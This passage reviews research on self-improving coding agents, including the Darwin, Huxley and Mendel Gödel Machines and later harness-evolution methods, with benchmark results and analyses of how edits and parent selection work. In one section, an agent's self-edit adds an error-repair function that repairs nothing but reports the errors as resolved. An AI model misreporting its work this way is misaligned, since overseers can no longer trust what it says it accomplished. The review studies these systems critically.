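Rong He also examined the SWE-bench edits that started from a prewritten goal. For example, if at least 10% of the parent's tasks had ended without a code change, the program had a 25% chance of assigning the goal "solve empty patches". The goal "solve context length" was available when the parent had run out of room in the conversation on a task it failed.

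Every working child agent with either goal that was tested on at least 50 tasks had reduced the problem it targeted. With the empty-patch goal, the share of empty results fell by an average of 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points for children produced by other edits.

But these figures leave out the attempts that failed. Only 18% of the attempts with the context-length goal produced a child that reached 50 tasks, compared with 40% of the other attempts. Such an edit probably has to change how the agent stores and shortens its conversation, and a mistake there can easily stop the agent from working. When Rong He counted every attempt and compared similar parents, the chance of getting a working child with less of the problem rose by 10 percentage points with the empty-patch goal and by 3 with the context-length goal. Both increases could be due to chance, since only 25 attempts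 had the empty-patch goal and 34 had the context-length goal.

Edits that started from a named goal raised the score by 0.34 points on average, about the same as edits based on o1's own diagnosis, which raised it by 0.33.

### More working children when agents edit themselves

The full system and the version with a fixed editor differed most clearly in the share of attempts that left a working agent.

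| Attempts that left a working agent | Agent edits itself | Fixed editor |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, whole run | 49% | 33% |
| SWE-bench, first half | 43% | 42% |
| SWE-bench, second half | 55% | 23% |
| Polyglot, whole run | 75% | 23% |

The fixed editor's 33% on SWE-bench matches the original paper's 32.5% after rounding. The full system's 49% corresponds to about 39 working agents, two fewer than in the original paper. Rong He does not explain the difference. The two analyses may define a working agent slightly differently, or they may count attempts differently, since the pooled data for these four runs contain 322 attempts and four runs of 80 would give 320. The original paper does not report these figures for Polyglot.

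On SWE-bench, the fixed-editor and self-editing versions began almost level, which makes sense because both started with the same agent as editor, but they moved apart as the agents improved. With the fixed editor, a parent that scored 10 points higher had about 0.39 times the odds of producing a working child, which would turn a 42% success rate into 22%. With self-editing, the odds were about a third higher for the same 10-point difference. The decline with the fixed editor fits the earlier explanation that it has to rewrite longer and longer files, but the analysis did not measure file length.

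If 43% of a system's children already work, this can multiply the number of working children per attempt by at most 2.3, because the share can't exceed 100%. The comparison also can't show whether an agent benefits from recognizing the code as its own, because the self-editing agents had better tools too.

### Selection without better edits

Rong He tested selection as an explanation for how the score could rise from 20% to 50% if the average edit did almost nothing. Suppose a parent solves 30% of its tasks and has two children, one that solves 24% and one that solves 36%. The children's average equals the parent's score, but the archive keeps both. Under the system's formula for drawing parents, the 36% child is almost three times as likely as its sibling to be chosen next. Its own children then vary around 36%, and one of them may reach 42%, which raises the best score even though the average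 edit adds nothing.

To see whether this process could produce the observed scores, Rong He simulated each SWE-bench run 2,000 times. The simulation drew each edit's true effect from a distribution with an average of zero, and the effects shrank as an agent approached a perfect score. It matched the real run's spread of effects, share of working children and noise, and it used the Darwin Gödel Machine's rules for drawing parents and filling the archive.

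| SWE-bench run | Best score observed | Median best score in simulation | Range of 90% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50% | 51% | 37% to 65% |
| Fixed editor | 39% | 44% | 31% to 59% |
| No archive | 23% | 24% | 23% to 27% |

The match is good, and the size of the steps makes it believable. The best agent was six edits from the starting agent, so those edits gained 5 points each on average, which is less than one standard deviation of the real effects. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one edit in five would gain at least that much.

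The simulation is still weaker evidence than the close medians suggest. Its settings came from the runs it was meant to reproduce, so the match is not an independent prediction. The range for the full system is 28 points wide, and many processes would produce a result within it. The result for the run without an archive follows almost automatically, because the simulation gave those edits no real effect. The simulation also doesn't explain why edits should have had real effects in two of the runs and none in the third. Rong He presents it as a check on whether selection is enough to explain the results, and does not exclude other explanations.

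Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, argue that an agent edits itself by programming, so an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing itself. Sakana AI claims more strongly that better results on coding tasks mean the agent "has also gotten better at improving itself". On this view, improvements compound because each good edit makes the next one easier.

In both accounts, gains accumulate because a child inherits its parent's tools. The accounts differ on whether a better agent also writes better edits. Rong He tested this in the full SWE-bench run by comparing each parent's score with the change its edit produced. He used half of the tasks for the parent's score and the other half for the change, because otherwise a parent that had been lucky on some tasks would have seemed to produce a bad edit when its child was merely less lucky. Better parents did not produce larger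 gains. If anything, their gains were smaller, although the interval just includes zero. The logs therefore support a limited form of compounding, in which better agents produce more children that work, giving selection more to choose from.

Researchers could test the disagreement directly by having both the starting agent and the best agent edit copies of the same twenty agents from the archive, many times each and with the same proposals. They would then test every child more than once on tasks not used in the run. If improvements compound in the stronger sense, the best agent's edits should raise scores more on average. If the effect is only on survival, more of the best agent's children should work, but those that do should gain no more than the starting agent's working children.

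A later system, by a team that included two of the same researchers, came close to such a test. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, measured an editor's skill by letting it make up to k new agents while the editor itself stayed fixed:

imp@k = test score of the best new agent − test score of the agent it started from

The researchers tested editors with k = 50 on a new kind of task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The editors came from earlier runs on reviewing research papers and designing rewards for training robots. Editors from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted by hand to those two tasks scored an imp@50 of 0.0, the same as the starting editor. In the new system, agents can also rewrite the step that decides what to improve, which the original kept fixed, and editors from this system scored 0.63. Transferring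 only the editing part of these agents gave 0.62, while transferring only the part that solves tasks gave 0.10.

This is good evidence that skill at editing can grow and carry over to other work, and that in the original system it did not carry over to work outside programming. It doesn't settle what happened on SWE-bench, where the tasks and the editing are both programming. The starting agent also scored zero partly because it answered in the wrong format, so some of the 0.63 may come from fixing the format. The measure looks only at the best of up to 50 agents, so an editor can raise it by writing better edits or by breaking fewer agents.

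The advantage of the transferred editors also seems to shrink over longer runs. After 200 rounds in which the editor could keep changing, agents that started from a transferred editor reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference well within chance. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Rewriting a sound set of instructions

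The logs could not show why particular edits helped or did harm, so Rong He also ran experiments in which the faults were known. The agent was Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model that followed a short set of written instructions called a playbook. The same model edited the playbook. It read the playbook, one question it had answered wrong, its own answer and the correct answer, and then wrote a new playbook. Each new playbook was tested on the same 180 reasoning questions.

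The sound playbook had three instructions: think step by step but briefly, finish with a line giving the answer, and answer multiple-choice questions with the letter. With it, the model answered 79.4% of the questions correctly. A faulty version added three bad rules, and the score fell to 53.3%. The two rules that did damage were to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten and to write counts as words.

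Rewriting the sound playbook lowered the score by 19.0 points on average, and only 4 of 27 rewrites improved it. Revising the faulty playbook raised the score by 5.4 points on average, and 21 of 28 revisions improved it. The average rewrite of the sound playbook repaired about 10 of its 37 failures but broke about 44 of its 143 correct answers. The average revision of the faulty one repaired about 21 of its 84 failures and broke about 11 of its 96 correct answers.

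Unlike the edits in the logs, these edits did respond to the failure that prompted them. Rewrites of the sound playbook fixed the failure shown 52% of the time and the other failures 27% of the time, compared with 61% and 24% for rewrites of the faulty playbook. An edit can therefore fix the failure that prompted it and still make the agent much worse.

Much of the damage to the sound playbook came from changes to the answer format. Of the 1,201 correct answers that the rewrites broke, 42% turned into different answers, 30% reached the length limit before the model gave an answer, 16% came in another format, and 12% ended without an answer line. Nine of the 27 rewrites kept the line about brevity and format word for word, and they lost 4.9 points on average, while the other 18 lost 26.0. The comparison wasn't controlled, so the rewrites that kept the line may also have been more careful in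 other ways.

The scoring rules also made the loss look larger than it would to a human reader. When Rong He let the model finish answers that the limit had cut off and accepted answers in other formats, the loss on the sound playbook shrank from 19.0 points to 9.8. But strict scoring may be more realistic for an agent that edits its own scaffold, because a program written to read tool calls in one format can't use a correct call in another.

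The editor also misdiagnosed some failures. When the rule about writing counts as words led the model to answer "five" instead of the correct "5", the editor often concluded that the model had failed to follow the rule. None of the 12 revisions prompted by such a failure removed the rule's effect, and two worded the rule more firmly. The editor did better with the rounding rule, which 5 of 6 revisions narrowed enough to repair the damage.

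In a second set of experiments, Rong He fixed the analysis plan in advance and kept the answer format outside the text that the editor could change. Rewriting a sound playbook then lowered the score on new questions by 0.2 to 1.0 points. This is consistent with the format having caused most of the earlier loss, although other parts of the set-up had changed too. Eight steps of editing, with a check that kept a new version only if it did at least as well as the old one, improved the sound playbook by about half a point on average. The same procedure added 13 to 15 points to a playbook with a planted rounding rule.

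Another agent wrote short programs to answer questions about a shop's database, using a small library of helper functions. It improved by 9.8 points on new questions, even without planted bugs, when the editor worked only on the relevant part of the code. The unmodified agent kept making the same mistakes, such as comparing prices in dollars with prices in cents, so one repair fixed many failures. In this experiment, the editor was told which part to change, but an agent editing its own code would have to find that part itself.

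The editors in these experiments were small models, far weaker than current ones and probably weaker than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet that edited the Darwin Gödel Machine. They also saw the failed question, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's editing agent saw only o1's general proposal. Either difference could explain why the small models' edits were directed and the edits in the logs were not. Rerunning part of the Darwin Gödel Machine with the failed task shown to the editing agent would help show which difference matters.

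## The Huxley-Gödel Machine: when a better score goes with worse descendants

Rong He analyzed the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs and found that agents with higher scores did not write better edits. A year before that analysis came out, Wang and colleagues had built the Huxley-Gödel Machine around a similar suspicion. It picks parents by how well their descendants have done. They released it in October 2025 and presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. With the same number of task attempts as the Darwin Gödel Machine, it solved two more of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks in less than half the computing time.

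### An edit can raise the score and harm the editor

An agent uses its scaffold both to solve benchmark tasks and to rewrite itself, and an edit can help with one and harm the other. Suppose an edit makes the agent run Django's tests after every change. Its score rises because many benchmark tasks concern Django. But when the agent edits its own code, the tests return irrelevant errors, and its edits get worse. The edited agent would still pass any gate based on its score, and the damage would appear only when its own children did badly.

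The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and the Darwin Gödel Machine both favour high-scoring agents as parents, so they rely on better-scoring agents rarely having worse descendants. Wang and colleagues call an agent's capacity to produce better agents its metaproductivity. They call the gap between metaproductivity and score the Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch.

### Judging an agent by its line

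Biologists call a common ancestor together with all its descendants a clade. Mammals form a clade, and primates form a smaller one within it. Wang and colleagues borrowed the idea from the biologist Julian Huxley and defined an agent's clade-metaproductivity as

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) over all a′ in C(a) ]

Here U is the share of tasks an agent solves, C(a) is the clade of agent a when the budget runs out, and E averages over the ways the rest of the run could go. CMP is therefore the expected score of the best agent in a's line at the end of the run. Since nobody can know this in the middle of a run, the system estimates it by pooling every test result in the clade so far:

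estimated CMP(a) = successes in the clade / (successes + failures in the clade)

In this invented tree, agents A and B are both children of the starting agent, and every agent has attempted 60 tasks:

| Agent | Parent | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Starting agent | 30 | 50% |
| A1 | A | 24 | 40% |
| A2 | A | 21 | 35% |
| B | Starting agent | 24 | 40% |
| B1 | B | 33 | 55% |
| B2 | B | 27 | 45% |
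| B3 | B1 | 36 | 60% |

Agent A scores higher than agent B, but both of A's children are worse than A, while both of B's children are better than B. A's clade (A and its descendants) has solved 75 of 180 tasks, or 42%, and B's has solved 120 of 240, or 50%, so the pooled estimate favours B. In a choice between A and B alone, SICA's rule would pick A if the two cost the same to run. The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula would pick A about 65% of the time, since each has two working children.

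The estimate is an average, but the definition is based on the best agent, so a line with one excellent agent and many poor ones would look worse than it is. The Huxley-Gödel Machine partly corrects for this by testing promising agents on more tasks, which gives them more weight in the average.

### How well scores predicted later success

To test whether scores are a poor guide to long-run success, Wang and colleagues ran all three systems and examined the finished trees. They measured each agent's success as the best score among its descendants, excluding the agent itself, and calculated how strongly each system's signal correlated with that score. For SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the signal was the agent's own benchmark score. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean none.

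| Signal | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The weighted figures give more weight to agents whose signal is based on more test results. Weighting does not change SICA's figures, because SICA tests every agent on the same number of tasks. The researchers excluded the agent's own results and the whole branch containing its best descendant from the Huxley-Gödel Machine's estimate, to avoid using a result to predict itself.

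All the correlations are positive, so agents with higher scores tended to have better descendants, but the tendency was weak. A correlation of 0.444 means that the score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in later success. That leaves plenty of room for hidden regressions, but the correlations don't measure how many there were.

The correlation is weak partly because of how the researchers measured long-run success. In a run that improves, the starting agent has one of the lowest scores, but it gets the highest possible value for long-run success because every later agent, including the best one, descends from it. This happens even if its own edits were poor. Other early agents with large clades benefit in the same way. This would lower the correlation even if better-scoring agents were always better editors.

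The samples are also small. SICA's SWE-bench run covered about six agents before it stalled, so at most five had children, and a correlation of 0.444 from five points is compatible with almost any true value. Without weighting, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead on SWE-bench is much smaller, at 0.512 against 0.444 and 0.406. Each of these figures comes from a different tree.

### Choosing parents by Thompson sampling

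The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for choosing among options whose payoffs are uncertain. For each agent, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 from the distribution

Beta( τ(1 + S), τ(1 + F) )

where S and F are the successes and failures in the agent's clade. The agent with the highest number becomes the next parent. The distribution centres near the clade's success rate and narrows as results accumulate. An agent with a poor record but few tests can still win, while one with a long poor record almost never does. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It starts at 1 and reaches 10 when a tenth of the budget is left, which narrows every distribution and makes the choice less adventurous.

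In the example, with τ = 1, B would beat A in about 95% of draws, but before either had children, A would have beaten B in about 86%. The system initially makes the same mistake as its predecessors and corrects it only after testing some of the children.

SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine test each new child on a batch of tasks before moving on. The Huxley-Gödel Machine runs one task at a time and chooses which agent to test by a second draw, based only on each agent's own results. It creates a new agent whenever N^0.6 is at least the number of agents in the tree, where N is the number of task attempts so far. After 800 attempts, this allows about 55 agents, compared with 13 if each agent had to attempt all 60 tasks.

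At the end, the program ranks agents by a pessimistic estimate of their true score, the 1st percentile of its distribution. It returns the agent with the highest estimate, which may not be the one with the highest success rate. An agent that solved all four of its tasks has an estimate of about 0.40, so it would lose to one that solved 30 of 50, which has an estimate of about 0.44.

Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) argue in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* that agents tested on only a few tasks can look good just because they got easy ones. Wang and colleagues report a related bias. Easy tasks finish sooner, so many agents started with a run of successes, and the effect faded only after about 50 attempts. With 800 attempts spread over some 55 agents, most would not have reached 50. Pooling results across a clade reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

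### Two more tasks, in less than half the time

Each system had 800 task attempts in the comparison where SICA stalled. For the Polyglot runs, Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini with two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder.

| System | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Computing time | Polyglot | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Stalled after repeated errors | 25.4% | 572 CPU-hours |
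| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.33% | 1,231 CPU-hours | 27.1% | 2,385 CPU-hours |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.67% | 517 CPU-hours | 30.5% | 347 CPU-hours |

On SWE-bench, the scores correspond to 30, 32 and 34 tasks. A gap of two tasks could easily be due to chance, and the paper reports no repeat runs. The order is the same on Polyglot, which makes a real advantage somewhat more likely.

The time savings are clearer, at a factor of 2.38 on SWE-bench and 6.9 on Polyglot, but they probably have little to do with the mismatch. The Huxley-Gödel Machine starts a new test or self-edit as soon as a processor is free, so processors spend less time waiting for a batch to finish. A system that chose parents by their own scores could do the same.

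A larger run gives better evidence that the edits were useful. Wang and colleagues used 8,000 attempts on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, starting from an agent that could only run terminal commands, and the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. They then tested the resulting agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks. On the 207 tasks that are not in SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%.

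*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* compares Huxley-Gödel selection with a simpler rule that follows each parent's own score, using twelve runs per setting and testing the resulting agents on tasks not used in the search. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Huxley-Gödel selection returned agents that solved 64.0% of the Polyglot tasks, against 60.4% for the simpler rule. With GPT-4o the figures were 25.7% and 23.0%. On HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, Huxley-Gödel selection led by about one point with either model. The comparison is biased toward Huxley-Gödel selection, because the simpler search used most of its budget to fit a predictor and tested only 24 children during the search itself, while Huxley-Gödel selection tested 144 or 176.

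### Children that did not work

Wang and colleagues don't define a non-working child or report how many there were, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine has no published crash rate. Its algorithm adds every child to the tree, but they built the system on the Darwin Gödel Machine's code, which discards children that can't edit. Some of that filtering may remain.

If broken children stay in the tree, they count against their parents. For example, if a parent has solved 30 of 60 tasks and its broken child fails all five of its own, the parent's clade estimate falls from 50% to 46%. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the child's failures would not count against the parent.

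One printed edit suggests how a child could break unnoticed. An agent recorded an attempt to improve itself in which all 29 tests passed, but the tests covered individual tools and never started the whole agent. The same change deleted the lines that save the agent's finished work to a file, along with the option that sets where to save it. If the controlling program still passed that option when starting the child, the child would stop with an error. Wang and colleagues print the record to illustrate how descriptions of edits end up nested inside other edits, and it doesn't show whether a later attempt restored the lines.

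The change also added a function for repairing errors automatically, but it repaired nothing. It wrote messages such as "Would attempt to install Python module" and then reported that it had resolved the errors.

### What the theorem assumes

The "Gödel" in the name refers to a theorem. Under certain assumptions, an agent that knew every CMP exactly could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, without searching for proofs. Wang and colleagues assume that:

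- only the final agent's score matters, with no rewards along the way
- tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it runs or what happened before
- searching for proofs costs nothing
- each self-edit uses exactly one unit of a known, finite budget

They also assume that the machine has complete knowledge of the utility function, so it never needs to run tests.

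The proof is about a machine that holds one parent and one child. It keeps one of them as the parent, discards the other, and creates a new child from the one it kept. It can't return to a discarded agent, so the final agent belongs to the clade of the one it chose. The expected final score after choosing an agent is therefore that agent's CMP, and the best policy is to always choose the agent with the higher CMP and keep the parent in a tie.

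Unlike the system in the theorem, the real one has only a rough estimate of CMP and can return to any agent in its tree. The theorem also counts self-edits against the budget and requires no testing, while the experiments limited the number of tests. The theorem is a good reason to consider an agent's descendants, but it does not guarantee that any particular edit will help.

### The Mendel Gödel Machine

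Liu and colleagues kept this way of choosing parents in the Mendel Gödel Machine (August 2026) and changed what the editor sees. In the earlier systems, an edit usually starts from the log of one failed task. The Mendel Gödel Machine still does this in about 10% of cases once all its methods are available. The other edits are split evenly between two kinds of comparison:

- *Reaction-norm mutation* shows the editor the same agent's logs on two different tasks, at least one of them a failure, and asks for a pattern behind them.
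- *Cross-lineage hybridization* shows logs from two agents in different lines that tried the same task. If only one of them solved it, the program edits the one that failed.

Comparing tasks can narrow down the cause of a failure. Suppose a failed task depends on five parts of the scaffold, one of them faulty. An editor that picks a part at random has a one in five chance of finding the fault. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only two of those parts, an editor that picks from those two has a one in two chance. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this, which holds only if the comparison points to the cause and the editor can use that information.

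In one run, an agent kept failing a JavaScript exercise about chess queens. Another lineage of agents had learned to read tests as exact requirements for names, values and error messages, and could solve the exercise. The program showed the failing agent a log from that lineage, and the failing agent then produced a child that solved the exercise.

The researchers also describe a way to favour tasks that some agent has already failed, which would create more opportunities for comparison. But their published settings give these tasks a weight of 1.0, the same as any other task, so the preference had no effect in the experiments.

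With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, and 200 task attempts, the Mendel Gödel Machine raised the score on the 60 SWE-bench tasks from 68.3% to 78.3%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine started from the same score and reached 73.3%, three tasks fewer. The gap was much larger on Polyglot, where the Mendel Gödel Machine rose from 50.8% to 93.2% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9%. The Mendel Gödel Machine's Polyglot score was 79.7% without reaction-norm mutation and 74.6% without hybridization. The best agent solved 210 of the full set of 225 Polyglot exercises.

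The agents from the Polyglot runs also differed on other benchmarks. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which uses larger and harder codebases, the starting agent solved 16.7%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent solved 13.3%, two tasks fewer, despite its 27-point gain on Polyglot. The Mendel Gödel Machine's agent solved 26.7%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could afford few independent runs, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

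None of these results measures whether the agents became better at editing themselves. The Mendel Gödel Machine adds a child to its tree only if the child passes a validity check, but Liu and colleagues do not report how many failed.

### Scores on the 60 tasks by late 2026

The Mendel Gödel Machine scored 78.3% on the 60-task subset, the highest of the systems compared here. Liu and colleagues give 61.7% for the same result in one appendix passage, but this must be a mistake, because their tables give 78.3% and the starting agent already scored 68.3%.

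| System | Model attempting the tasks | Task attempts | Start | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | GPT-5 mini | 800 | 40.0% | 53.3% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | GPT-5 mini | 800 | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 200 | 33.3% | 40.0% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 200 | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 200 | 68.3% | 73.3% |
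| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 200 | 68.3% | 78.3% |

Most of the rise from 56.7% to 78.3% comes from the base model. Replacing GPT-5 mini with Qwen3.6 raised the starting score by 28 points, more than any system in the table gained by editing itself. Qwen3-Coder-Next is a larger model built for programming, yet it led to much lower scores. Liu and colleagues note that Qwen3.6 does better on general reasoning tests, and suggest that self-editing depends more on diagnosing failures than on writing code. However, the two models differ in many ways, so comparing them isn't enough to confirm this.

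The best scaffold from the Qwen3.6 run also helped other models without further edits. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on the same tasks from 45.0% to 75.0%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine's scaffold raised it to 70.0%.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compares the two systems on a different set of 60 tasks, from SWE-bench Pro. Five members of its team also worked on the Huxley-Gödel project. Both systems started from an agent that solved 60.0% of the tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%, a difference of about one task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine was again faster, by a factor of about 2.8.

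## Deciding whether to keep a self-edit: tests, predictions and rollback

The Huxley and Mendel Gödel Machines mainly improved the choice of parents, but a system also has to decide which children to keep. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept any child that passed its ten-task check and relied on its archive to limit the damage from bad ones. In 2026, other groups worked with much stronger models. Some kept any child that ran, and others tried to judge an edit without running a benchmark.

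### Keeping every version that runs

In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), four models rewrote the scaffold they were running on, starting from a 49-line Python file with a short system prompt, a command tool and a basic agent loop.

In each iteration, the model first attempted 60 tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks:

- Terminal-Bench 2.1, long engineering tasks in a terminal
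- GAIA2, requests in a simulated phone where new messages keep arriving
- OfficeQA Pro, calculations based on old US Treasury bulletins
- τ³-Bench banking, conversations with a simulated bank customer
- SWE-Bench Pro

The same model, running in the same scaffold, then received the full records of these attempts and edited the scaffold's code. It also kept a notebook on which earlier edits had worked and passed it to the next iteration. The model could change any file in the scaffold but not the underlying program, which gives the scaffold only two functions, one to send messages to the model and one to run a command.

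A child replaced its parent if it met four conditions, with no comparison of their scores. The edit had to stay inside the scaffold, change something besides the notebook, and keep within a limit on new lines. The child also had to complete one task run with a mock model, a program that stands in for the real one. The instructions included the command for this check, so the model could run it before submitting the edit.

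If an editing session failed, the parent stayed in place and a repair session tried to fix the cause. If that failed too, an older version of the agent would make the next attempt, because a broken scaffold may be unable to repair itself. The experiments never needed this last step. Across 34 updates, only one of the 35 editing sessions failed, when GLM-5.3-Flash wrote a test script that never finished and the session ran out of time. A repair session added a time limit on commands, and the second try succeeded.

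The table shows average scores on tasks that the models had not seen while editing. The last column gives the score with an engineer-built scaffold, Claude Code for the GLM models and Codex for the GPT models.

| Model | Starting scaffold | After five updates | Change (95% interval) | Engineers' scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | +5.3 (1.4 to 9.1) | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, three runs | 55.7% | 60.6% | +5.0 (1.5 to 8.6) | 59.6% |
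| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | +1.9 (−2.0 to 6.0) | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | −9.2 (−13.8 to −4.8) | 54.8% |

Sol's gain came almost entirely from tasks on which the starting scaffold had stopped with an error or run out of time. Its evolved scaffold also gained an average of 12.5 points on five benchmarks not used in the editing. Most of that gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions over about 100,000 stored web pages, where the score rose from 34% to 90%. The starting scaffold put the whole output of every command into the conversation, and a broad search could return tens of millions of characters. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was 1.6 points, which could be chance.

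### Regressions that still run

GPT-5.6 Luna ended nine points below its starting scaffold, although each version passed the check. Its first update deleted older messages when a conversation grew long, and the next three cut the retained text from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Runs had become longer because the model was losing information it needed, but Luna attributed this to useless repetition and deleted even more. In GAIA2 the user's request reaches the model as a tool result, so it was deleted in 89 of 100 test runs. Across the five benchmarks, the share of runs that hit the time limit rose from 6% to 31%.

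A gate that compared scores might not have stopped this decline either. A nine-point fall spread evenly over five updates is less than two points per update, and chance moves a score on 60 tasks by more than that. Comparing each child with the starting scaffold as well as its parent would have made the decline easier to spot.

GPT-5.6 Sol made a more sudden mistake. After the first five updates, it made two more updates using batches of tasks from Claw-Eval, a benchmark that includes tasks with images and video. Each batch also contained 20 tasks that the agent had already solved, to protect its older skills. These updates raised its score on the image and video tasks by 10.4 points, but the last one added a rule that ended a task as soon as the agent sent the user a message.

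Sol had a plausible reason for this rule. In one record, the agent asked the user a question, got no reply and placed an order that it could not undo, and the message tool's description said that sending a message ended the agent's turn. But in one category of GAIA2 tasks, the situation changes after the first message and the agent has to keep working. The agent solved 8 of 20 such test tasks before the update and none afterwards, and its GAIA2 score fell from 47% to 38%. None of the replayed tasks in that batch came from this category, and there was no later update that might have exposed the problem.

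Another regression was visible only in the cost. In two of Sol's three runs, the scaffold began rewriting earlier parts of the conversation before every call to the model. Providers charge far less for text that repeats the start of an earlier request, and the rewriting cut the share of text that qualified for this discount from over 90% to between 25% and 33%. These two runs cost $650 and $624, while the third, which used about as much text, cost $203.

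### Code growth under a limit on new lines

Xu limited the number of new lines per update because early trials without a limit had produced bloated scaffolds. In one of them, the code grew from 49 to 1,210 lines in five updates and included patterns that fitted only individual tasks. The limit fell from 500 lines in the first update to 100 in the fifth. GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffolds grew quickly at first and then slowed down:

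| Lines of code after update | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 49 | 279 | 343 | 394 | 414 | 430 |
| Second run | 49 | 292 | 332 | 468 | 523 | 562 |
| Third run | 49 | 429 | 547 | 602 | 624 | 621 |

The limit may not explain the slowdown. In its first run, Sol added 262 lines under a 500-line limit and 20 under a 100-line limit. The early trials also used a higher reasoning setting, which may have led to larger edits. But the two GLM models did come close to the 500-line limit, adding 498 and 496 lines in their first updates.

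The four models' scaffolds had between 221 and 1,086 lines after five updates. Luna did the most damage but added only 197 lines in its first four updates, so a small edit is not necessarily safe.

### Judging children by reading their code

In November 2026, Ren and colleagues presented a method called ELITE, which uses no benchmark results while an agent is improving itself. Each generation has four steps:

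1. The model reads its own code and proposes seven improvements, then builds each one separately from the same parent.
2. A first gate checks that each child compiles, loads, has the required functions and changes only permitted files.
3. The model reads the remaining children, decides which of their new mechanisms fit together, and writes one new child that combines them.
4. A second gate briefly tests how the combined child calls tools and whether its main loop runs. If it fails, the parent stays.

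In one published run of ten generations with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, three generations failed while the model was still composing its proposals. The other seven produced 48 children, of which 41 passed the first gate. They also produced seven combined children, of which five passed the second gate. Of the two that failed, one broke a rule on the order of tool calls and the other exceeded a limit on calls.

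Together, the five accepted updates raised the score on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks from 60.0% to 86.7%. The researchers measured this only after the run ended. Two of the five updates lowered the score, and the method has no archive from which to recover a better version.

The first gate caught little in this run. Six of its seven rejections were false alarms from a type check, and the seventh was for changing a file outside the permitted area. One of the seven children in the first successful generation solved only two of 60 tasks (3.3%), while the others solved between 76.7% and 83.3%. If the gate rejected this child, it was probably for a reason unrelated to its low score. The combined child did not inherit the fault and scored 81.7%.

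Without either gate, the final agents solved an average of 52.0% of tasks over three benchmarks, compared with 62.7% for the starting agent and 76.1% for the full method. Because the first gate caught so little in the detailed run, most of the benefit may have come from the second, which keeps a broken combined child from becoming the only parent.

Reading code was a fair but imperfect guide to performance. In a small test on ten tasks, the combined children solved 68% on average and the children they drew on solved 48%. This comparison slightly favors the combined children, because a single broken child can pull down the 48% average. When the model picked one of the seven children instead of combining them, the average across the three benchmarks fell to 71.8%, but the researchers ran this variant only once.

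ELITE's great advantage is that it is faster and cheaper to run. A run took 4.9 hours and cost about $8, compared with 43 hours and $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 16 hours and $30 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, both of which used at least 800 task attempts. ELITE's average score on SWE-bench Pro was only one to three points lower than theirs. With a different base model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, the gap was about three to four points.

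### Predicting a score from the text of an edit

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* describes a way to rank edits before running them. An embedding model turns the text of an edit into a long list of numbers, and a random projection reduces this list to eight numbers, e. The predicted score is

v = w · (R, e) + b

where R is the parent's score. The weights w and the constant b come from 96 practice edits, each tested four times on 16 tasks. At each step of the search, the agent proposes eight edits, and the program tests only the one with the highest predicted score. It keeps the four best agents as an archive.

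The predictions were only slightly informative. Their rank correlation with the measured scores was between 0.18 and 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. They still help in choosing among eight edits. If scores follow a bell curve, a perfect predictor would pick an edit about 1.4 standard deviations better than average, and these predictions would pick one roughly 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations better.

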